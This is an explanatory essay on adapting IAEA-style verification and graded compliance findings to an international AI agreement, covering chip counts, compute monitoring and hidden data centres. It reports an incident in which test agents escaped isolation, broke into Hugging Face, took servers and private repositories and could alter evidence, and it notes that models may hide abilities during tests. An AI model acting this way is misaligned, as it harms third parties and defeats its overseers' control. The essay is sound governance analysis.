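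MIRI's draft would slow the decline by also restricting research on better algorithms. Counting chips can't verify this restriction, so Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. That is few enough for a government to keep track of, although the estimate is rough and a single researcher could find a better algorithm.

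### Verifying declared computing

An inspectorate would begin with a register of chips. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a confidential hardware inventory for each data centre, modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that states send to the IAEA. The inventory would cover the chips and the memory, servers, networking and cooling equipment around them.

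Chips are separate items, so they are much easier to count than plutonium powder, and a state has to remove a great many of them before the loss matters. Suppose a data centre has registered 100,000 chips and 32,000 are missing. Each randomly chosen chip has a 32% chance of being absent, so inspectors who check six have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. If the same number were missing from a million registered chips, they would need about 70 checks, still fewer than the 175 for the plutonium store described earlier.

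That advantage would shrink along with the significant quantity. If that quantity fell to 3,600 chips, inspectors would need about 640 checks at the million-chip site. They would also have to confirm that each item was a working chip and not a dummy.

The harder problem is what the chips compute. A data centre with every chip in place can still carry out a forbidden run.

An AI inspectorate would naturally start with records of workloads. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes an audit in which cloud companies, which rent out computing, use their usage logs and bills to add up how much computing each customer has used. The companies would need to share their figures, because a customer could divide its work between them. A developer could also divide a run between countries. If it used 11,000 chips in each of three countries for 90 days, the computing in each country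 would be well below the limit, but the whole run would exceed it. The inspectorate would therefore have to combine records across borders before it could clear any one state.

Inspectors could also draw up a balance of computing, similar to the IAEA's material balance. They would use power meters and other sensors to estimate the total work a site's chips did, then compare it with the total for all its declared jobs. Any difference would be computing unaccounted for.

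Large sites would then cause the same trouble as large reprocessing plants. If the balance had a standard error of 1% and inspectors used the same test as in the plutonium example, a yearly balance could detect one significant quantity only at sites with up to about 240,000 chips. With an error of 5%, the limit would be about 48,000 chips. Monthly balances would raise both limits about twelvefold, but only for a run that took place within a single month. Nobody knows which error is realistic, and Baker and colleagues list estimating a workload's expected utilisation and power use among the unsolved research problems.

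Even a perfect balance would depend on honest descriptions of the declared jobs. One way to test a description is to repeat part of the job on computers that the inspectors trust and see whether the result matches. Koopmanschap and Barten trace this idea to a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, and three of the eight proposals they compare include it.

Repeating a job requires the developer's code, data and model, which are among its most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues would use cryptographic commitments to protect them. A commitment is a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Equipment in the data centre would produce commitments while a job ran. The developer would later send the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded jointly. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the commitments and check whether the job had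 followed the rules, and only the verdict would leave the building.

Researchers have suggested several places to collect the evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's computers and the outside world, so that inspectors would not have to trust each chip. Other researchers would measure the chips' electricity use.

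In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether the current supplied to a chip could reveal undeclared training. He clamped a probe around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, answering queries or training a model. He then fitted a statistical model to the permitted work alone, so that it would flag anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

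These are good results for a method that needs no examples of cheating. Earlier classifiers learned from such examples and reached 97% or 98% in ordinary tests, but one fell to 43% against a disguise it had not been trained on.

The experiment was also much simpler than monitoring a data centre, with one chip, a very small model and an operator who did not adapt to the monitor. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, since a forbidden run would set off thousands at once, but Kimpson did not test this.

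The monitor also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left one kind of declared work out of the recording, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly, which inspectors would notice. But when training contaminated the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm. Testing the monitor with known training exposes some of these failures but not all. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with a state's first declaration, because any mistake they accept in it can distort their later checks.

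### Looking for undeclared chips

To reach a finding about a whole state, inspectors would start with the manufacturers. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Another, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms supply the special memory. Inspectors with access to these firms could follow every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

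The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, about 31 times the number needed for a 90-day run. Most of these chips probably belong to ordinary smaller firms around the world, but the sales records can't show that. Tracing a chip to its owner also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located the buildings that house only 15% of all the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

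Satellites can find large data centres because the chips need so much cooling. The last two columns of the table show when a site of each size could complete, in 90 days, a run equal in capability to one of 10^26 operations today.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | What is visible from outside | At 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of that size | 13 months | 8 months |
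| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 3.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |

Today's run on 32,000 chips would draw about 32 megawatts, comfortably above the power level at which satellites work well. A developer willing to wait a year would need only 8,000 chips, which would draw less power than that level.

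The evidence for that point is thin. It comes from a single image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the only four below that size. Intelligence agencies may well do better. But the test involved no attempt at concealment, and Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the 32,000 in the example.

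Electricity records could help, if the power companies cooperate. A data centre draws a high, steady load, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. Inspectors could investigate that many one by one, but there are between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

People could report what instruments miss, since a large project needs engineers, builders and technicians, any of whom might disclose a violation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence activities the most readily available methods, since none requires new technology. How well these methods work is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Small sites are again the hardest to find, because they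 employ few people.

To act on a tip, inspectors would need to enter an undeclared building, so the agreement would have to include something like the additional protocol from the start. Scher and colleagues list challenge inspections among their ways of finding chips. A state that refused such access could receive at most a finding about its registered chips.

### When would missing access mean no conclusion?

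The IAEA has not published a numerical threshold for how much lost access prevents a conclusion, but an AI agreement could set one. For example, the inspectorate might draw no conclusion about a site once the computing it had failed to monitor there reached one significant quantity.

| Chips at the site | Longest gap today | After one year at 3 times | After two years at 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
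| 32,000 | 90 days | 30 days | 10 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 1 day | 8 hours |

This assumes the parties lower the limit as algorithms improve. If they kept it at 10^26 operations, the gaps in the second column would apply every year for chips of the same speed.

The inspectorate would have to add up gaps across sites, since several short gaps could together hide a complete run. It could leave out chips it knew had no power. MIRI's draft already provides for switching chips off, and continuously verifying that they stay off, where inspectors cannot otherwise be sure what the chips are doing.

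A gap in monitoring would be harder to repair under an AI agreement than under nuclear safeguards, because inspectors can measure uranium again, but a chip keeps no lasting record of its past work. If a site with 100,000 chips went unmonitored for two months, inspectors might find every chip in place and still not know whether anyone had used them for a forbidden run. Stored logs or power readings could show whether they had, if nobody had been able to alter those records.

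A model trained in a forbidden run would also outlast the gap. Its owner could copy it and use it elsewhere for years, even if every later inspection of the original chips found no violation. The agreement would therefore have to set for how long a gap counts against the finding for the whole state. One calendar year, the period each IAEA conclusion covers, seems too short.

Some gaps might be permanent. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and a government might refuse to let anyone monitor the computers they use. If those computers contained more than about 8,000 chips in total, they could perform 10^26 operations every year, and the inspectorate could never give that state a complete finding.

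The parties would also have to decide how to treat a refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest they could either presume that the state has broken the main rule or treat the refusal as a separate, procedural breach. The presumption would be hard on a state that couldn't provide evidence because its data centre had been bombed or its sensors had failed. If refusal were a separate breach, the inspectorate could report the missing evidence without guessing at the reason, and governments could still act on the report.

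### What is feasible now, and how long would the rest take?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as "currently deployable", but labour-intensive and unable to monitor continuously. The strongest kind of audit, which would combine short-notice visits, dismantling sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

Krawec gives hardware inventories a low rating for feasibility, mostly because no international body has the power to demand a list of chips, even though making one is easy. She rates a public database of news, research papers and shipping data much higher, because independent researchers could build it without any government's consent.

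| Method | Ready now? | Time or work still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Public database on AI development | Yes, says Krawec | Funding |
| Site inspections | Yes, technically | An agreement that grants access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Mostly | Little preparation, but unclear effectiveness |
| Monitoring devices outside the chips | No | Perhaps only several months to build and install, say Harack and colleagues |
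| New monitoring features inside chips | No | Several years before enough new chips have them |
| Reliable checks on all data-centre computing | No | Feasible given five years of serious effort, say Harack and colleagues |
| Finding small hidden sites | No | No estimate from Koopmanschap and Barten |

Harack and colleagues' estimate of several months is the best case for building and installing devices, and they acknowledge that many questions about cost, time and difficulty remain open. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect states to be able to get round the devices until substantial further research is done. Building a sensor could well take months, but showing that a hostile government can't fool it will probably take much longer.

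Both papers appeared in July 2025, and the public evidence doesn't suggest that the five years of serious effort have begun. When Kimpson published his experiment in November 2026, he could find no earlier test of his approach with signals from outside the chip. There is some political interest. In the same week that Kimpson published, researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere released a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on what cooperation between the two countries could and could not achieve.

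If the hypothetical agreement took effect now, its inspectors could probably confirm that registered chips were where they should be. They could not yet verify what those chips had computed, and their finding that a large country had no hidden cluster would be weak evidence if its government was determined to hide one. The tools for declared data centres might be ready in five years. By then, if efficiency kept improving threefold each year, a model that takes 32,000 chips today would need about 130.

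## Should an AI agreement report compliance in this way?

By mid-November 2026 no government had announced an AI agreement with international verification. The White House accord that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September is voluntary. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) criticises it for leaving audits to the companies' boards and for naming no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. The dialogue between the United States and China is only a channel for talks. The drafters of the first agreement with inspections can therefore still copy the IAEA's conclusions, adapt them or choose another way to report.

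### Who has proposed an IAEA for AI?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February that the world may need "something like an IAEA" that can respond rapidly to change, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Such a body would inspect his own company. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, points out that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work, and treats the IAEA as proof that governments can create a body that does.

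*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the IAEA's verification a "vital role model" because it combines many methods and has repeatedly detected violations, including Iran's undeclared enrichment in the early 2000s. The Iranian case is weaker evidence of detection than it seems, because an Iranian opposition group had publicly named the enrichment site before inspectors visited it.

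*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) responds to critics who say governments don't agree on the danger. It finds a good deal of agreement that advanced AI could threaten national security, and notes that the IAEA also started small. The Agency's first safeguards rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

Others doubt the model would work. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the technology's spread is difficult to control. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that the IAEA's authority rests on things inspectors can count and measure, such as centrifuges and isotopes, and that AI capabilities have no equivalent.

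This debate is mostly about whether to have an agency and what it could check. Baker and colleagues come closest to discussing findings, since they start from the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. But nobody seems to have proposed using the IAEA's graded conclusions for AI. The arguments for and against copying them are therefore original analysis, based on the nuclear record and on what researchers know about monitoring AI.

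### What graded findings would offer

A graded finding can reflect how much access inspectors had. In its first years, an AI inspectorate could probably count chips but not verify what they had computed. If it could report only "compliant" or "non-compliant", it would have to claim too much or stay silent. With graded findings, it could confirm the number of chips without making a claim about their use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. Some states would allow that access and others wouldn't, so it makes sense for the findings about them to differ.

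The grades could also encourage states to be more open, although a favourable finding is a small reward on its own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an analysis of the NPT as a model for AI, in which the larger reward is access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement might offer access to markets, with a strong finding as one condition of entry. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, whose commentary PYMNTS summarises, suggest that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil should admit AI companies only if they meet common safety requirements, including independent audits.

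Fixed grades reward only some kinds of openness, though. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in September that Saudi Arabia was preparing to use a bilateral agreement to give the IAEA extra powers to check uranium enrichment and conversion. Saudi Arabia has no additional protocol, so it can't receive the broader conclusion, however much inspectors learn from these checks. An AI agreement with the same grades would give a state little credit for access that fell just short of the next grade.

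The third attraction is that inspectors could report when they can't verify compliance, as Article 19 allows in the nuclear case. A state couldn't avoid scrutiny by refusing access and then pointing to the lack of proof that it broke the agreement. This matters more for AI, where a gap in monitoring is harder to repair.

"Unable to verify" could become the usual finding for any state with many data centres. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA resolves some ambiguous findings by taking a facility's inventory again, which is slow and expensive. An AI inspectorate often wouldn't have that option. If sensors failed somewhere in every large country every year, governments would soon stop treating "unable to verify" as a warning.

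Inspectors could report facts and leave governments to judge compliance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that verification loses legitimacy once its results enter a political process that great powers dominate. That fairly describes the dispute over Iran, but letting inspectors declare breaches would only shift the political pressure onto them.

An AI agreement would also strain this division in a way the IAEA has mostly avoided, because the IAEA inspects so little in the five nuclear-weapon states. The United States and China would be the most important states to inspect and probably the most powerful members of the board that judged the results. The nuclear record offers little evidence of how inspectors would fare in that position.

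### A copied model leaves nothing missing

Nuclear accounting works because material can't be in two places. If someone steals 8 kilograms of plutonium, the store holds 8 kilograms less than its books record. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inspector checking the books against the models on site would find no discrepancy.

A thief would copy the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. An inspectorate could never conclude from an inventory that a declared model had "remained" in one place, because copying leaves the original where it was.

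*Domestic frontier AI regulation* acknowledges that a trained model is intangible but points out that developing one takes very expensive equipment and a lot of energy. This answers the objection only for rules about developing models, not for rules about possessing them. How well the IAEA's conclusions would transfer therefore depends on what the agreement prohibits.

| Rule | What inspectors would examine | Would a finding like the IAEA's fit? |
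|---|---|---|
| No unregistered chips | Chips and sales records | Yes |
| No training run above a limit without a permit | Chips and records of their use | Yes, if monitoring works |
| No possession of a certain model | Copies of a file | No |
| No model with a certain dangerous ability | The model's performance in tests | Only partly |
| No AI attacks on other people's computers | Logs and witnesses after an attack | No |

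*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* also argues that an inspector has to be as capable as the system whose abilities it checks, which is an objection to the fourth rule. This overstates the problem, because testers can see that a model has broken into a computer without being able to do it themselves. But a model might hide an ability during testing, and a less capable tester could well miss that. A clean test result, like a search that finds no hidden laboratory, would then not prove that there is nothing to find.

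Many proposed red lines for AI resemble the last rule. They prohibit events, such as a model copying itself without permission, that don't change any stock inspectors could measure at the end of the year.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An event of this kind happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models ran as agents, which can take long series of actions without a person directing each one. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They gained control of some of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents were trying to solve the tasks in the test.

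| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents began leaving each other notes in a shared software store |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI took the compromised store offline, then resumed testing two days later |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in |
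| 19–20 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity and linked it to the break-in |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its report, and outside researchers published theirs |

An inventory of chips would have shown nothing wrong, because OpenAI's chips stayed in their racks. The company could also have truthfully said it was using them for testing. Under an agreement that copied the IAEA's system, OpenAI's computing could have received a clean finding for the year. On the IAEA's timetable, the governing board would have seen that finding the following June, eleven months after the attack.

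METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) needed different evidence. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. The first set of records had only about 285 transcripts. OpenAI supplied a much larger set after METR described in an early draft what was missing.

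This was useful work, and METR praises OpenAI's openness, but OpenAI had a lot of control over it. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. OpenAI also set the dates covered, which excluded part of the agents' attack on its own systems. It could remove any non-public information from the report. METR writes that, apart from removals the report mentions, OpenAI took out nothing important to METR's conclusions.

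METR also acknowledges that its researchers worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This worry affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

Common Dreams quotes two commentators, Arnold and Llerena, who object that the only people to examine the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They want a US agency that could compel documents and testimony, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. METR's request is milder, since according to The Decoder it wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's work.

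If an AI agreement contained red lines about events, it would need investigators like these as well as an inventory. They would have to arrive within days, because records may not last. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied its agents' messages, the agents had enough access to alter some of the evidence. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed anything important but can't rule it out.

### Slow reports and private evidence

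A yearly report also seems slow for a field that changes in months. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the computing needed for an equally capable model would fall to about a fifth in the seventeen months that can pass before the IAEA's Board discusses an event.

This objection is the easiest to meet, because the conclusions don't have to be yearly. The IAEA already reports on urgent cases during the year. Krawec describes a voluntary scheme that lets states report to the Agency monthly or quarterly, rather than once a year as the additional protocol requires. The Agency's database of news and other public sources is updated twice a day. An AI inspectorate could issue its findings quarterly and report serious gaps immediately. Each quarterly finding would rest on less evidence, and the inspectorate would need more staff.

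Evidence would be harder to obtain under an AI agreement. A state under IAEA safeguards has to keep its own accounts of nuclear material and answer for them. In AI, companies hold most of the records that matter, including workload logs and the models themselves, and governments have limited access to them. Accascina notes that Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test new models under voluntary agreements with the laboratories.

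The parties could solve part of this by requiring each state to pass a law that gives inspectors access to its companies. The inspectorate could then treat a company's refusal as the state's failure, just as the IAEA would if a power company locked inspectors out. But a single finding for the United States would combine the records of several competing companies, and one uncooperative company could worsen the finding for all of them. Separate findings for each company would be fairer and more informative. The IAEA did something similar when it split its conclusion on Iran by facility.

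Companies have some reason to cooperate. Accascina observes that laboratories already submit models for testing because they can cite the result as a credential. But a company that expects a bad result does not have this reason.

### Other ways to report compliance

Other international bodies divide the work between experts and governments differently.

| Body | What the experts report | Who decides what it means |
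|---|---|---|
| IAEA | What they can conclude about nuclear material each year | The Board of Governors |
| Chemical weapons investigators | Who carried out a particular attack | The organisation's member states, and possibly courts |
| Nuclear test-ban organisation | Data on possible explosions | Each state for itself at first |
| Financial Action Task Force | Ratings of a country's laws and their results | A meeting of the member governments |

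A team at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) identifies who used chemical weapons in Syria. It reports a conclusion when it has "reasonable grounds" to believe it, a standard that international fact-finding bodies commonly use. In its fifth report (OPCW, 2026), the team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements and found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a cylinder of chlorine on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The team makes purely factual findings and has no authority to find that Syria broke the Chemical Weapons Convention.

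This model suits AI incidents well because investigators can name a culprit without going beyond their evidence. The team's first report (OPCW 2020) attributed three attacks to the Syrian air force but drew no definitive conclusion about the specific chain of command. An AI investigator might likewise establish that a company's agents broke into a computer without establishing which managers knew.

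The drawback is that the team can't compel anyone to give it evidence. Syria first cooperated after its government fell in December 2024, and the report on Kafr Zeita came out more than nine years after the attack. A clear finding also doesn't guarantee a response. When the team published its third report, the Director-General said that the world now knew the facts and that it was "up to the international community to take action" (OPCW, 2023).

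The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, leaves even more of the judgement to governments. Its protocol, as published by the CTBTO, which runs the monitoring, provides for 321 stations that listen for explosions or sample the air for radioactive particles. A data centre filters out events that look natural or non-nuclear. It scores each event on how well it fits the filter's criteria but does not declare that anyone has tested a bomb. If a state asks the centre's experts to help identify an event, their analysis counts as that state's product, though all other states may see it.

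An AI inspectorate could publish readings in the same way, without a verdict. That would reduce arguments about bias, but it would work less well than it does for nuclear tests. A state can't stop its neighbours' instruments from detecting the shock of an explosion, but the sensors in a data centre work only with the host's consent. Few governments have the experts to interpret the readings, which might also reveal trade secrets.

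The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, goes furthest in grading. Experts, mostly from other governments, visit a country and rate its laws and institutions against 40 recommendations, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". They separately rate how well those laws and institutions work in practice, from "high" to "low". Countries with serious weaknesses can end up on a public list, which may make foreign banks wary of them.

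The two sets of marks are worth copying because they distinguish having good laws from getting good results. But the FATF mostly assesses systems and doesn't search for a particular hidden transaction. Its evaluations are also years apart. And once a grade affects a country's banks, its government has a strong reason to lobby for a better one.

### A finding in two parts

An AI inspectorate could report both the coverage of a finding, meaning what inspectors could and could not check, and their confidence in it, meaning how likely they were to notice a breach in the part they checked. This format is an original suggestion, although METR's report comes close to it. METR estimates that it saw a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. Separately, it warns that it relied heavily on AI to analyse the records and might have missed errors. The model it used, GPT-5.6 Sol,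 had taken part in the incident, and Greenblatt (2026) estimates that it accounted for about 5% of the activity.

Take an invented country with a million registered chips, under the earlier hypothetical ban on unpermitted training runs above 10^26 operations. One such run takes about 2.9 million chip-days. During the year, a military site with 6,000 chips never admitted inspectors, and the sensors at a commercial site with 30,000 chips failed for 45 days. The computing they missed is

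6,000 × 365 + 30,000 × 45 = 3.54 million chip-days.

The country's chips were available for 365 million chip-days, and inspectors covered 99% of them. The missing 1% is enough for 1.2 forbidden runs. The gap at either site alone would have been too small for a run, but a developer could have started one at one site and finished it at the other. The inspectorate should always state the gap in forbidden runs as well as in per cent, because the percentage alone doesn't show whether a run was possible.

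Suppose the inspectorate measured confidence by secretly staging 60 test runs on monitored chips, and its monitors detected 57, or 95%. With so few tests, the true detection rate could be as low as about 87%. The finding might then look like this.

| Question | Coverage | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the registered chips present? | Every site except the military one | High | None missing |
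| Did they carry out a forbidden run? | 99% of chip-days, with a gap of 1.2 runs | 95% in tests, and probably at least 87% | No indication |
| Are there undeclared data centres above 10 megawatts? | Whole country, from satellite images and power records | Moderate | No indication |
| Are there smaller undeclared data centres? | Tips from informants only | Low | No conclusion |

In the IAEA's format, the second row would probably become "no conclusion", because the gap exceeds one run. That would hide the fact that inspectors had checked almost everything, though a clean conclusion would hide the gap.

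The inspectorate shouldn't combine the two parts into one score. Suppose another government thinks there is a 10% chance that this country carried out a forbidden run on its registered chips. How much the clean result should reassure that government depends on where it thinks a cheating country would have carried out the run.

| Chance that a cheat would use the gaps | Chance of a forbidden run after the clean result |
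|---|---|
| 1%, as if it chose chips at random | 0.7% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 9.1% |

A government that planned to cheat would probably know where the gaps were and use them, so the last row is the most realistic. In that case, the monitors' 95% success rate makes almost no difference. Multiplying 99% by 95% would give a score of 94%, which wouldn't show this.

### What the second part would cost

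The finding would be harder to read than the IAEA's. A minister can read "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in a few seconds and compare it with last year's sentence. With the table above, many newspapers would report that inspectors had cleared 99% of the country's chips. Words such as "moderate" would need published definitions, or each year's staff could use them differently. Even the 95% would be less reliable than it looked, because it covers only the kinds of cheating that the inspectors thought to test.

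A report with a coverage column would also be harder to negotiate, because the column shows how many chips the army has, and many governments would refuse to reveal that. They might agree to certify that a closed site had fewer than a stated number of chips. A natural limit for a single site would be 8,000, since that many chips would take about a year to complete one run.

Reporting confidence levels would cause more trouble, because an exact detection rate would help states cheat. The inspectorate could give exact figures only to its governing board and publish broad bands, but the states best able to cheat would probably have seats on the board. Governments would also dislike a "low" confidence grade, even where it described the inspectors' search and not the country's behaviour. They would press for a better one, as they do with the FATF.

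Coverage is easier to agree on than confidence, because both the state and the inspectors can count the chips, sites and days involved. Negotiators could require reports to state coverage from the first year, and to add confidence once inspectors had tested their monitors often enough to estimate it credibly.
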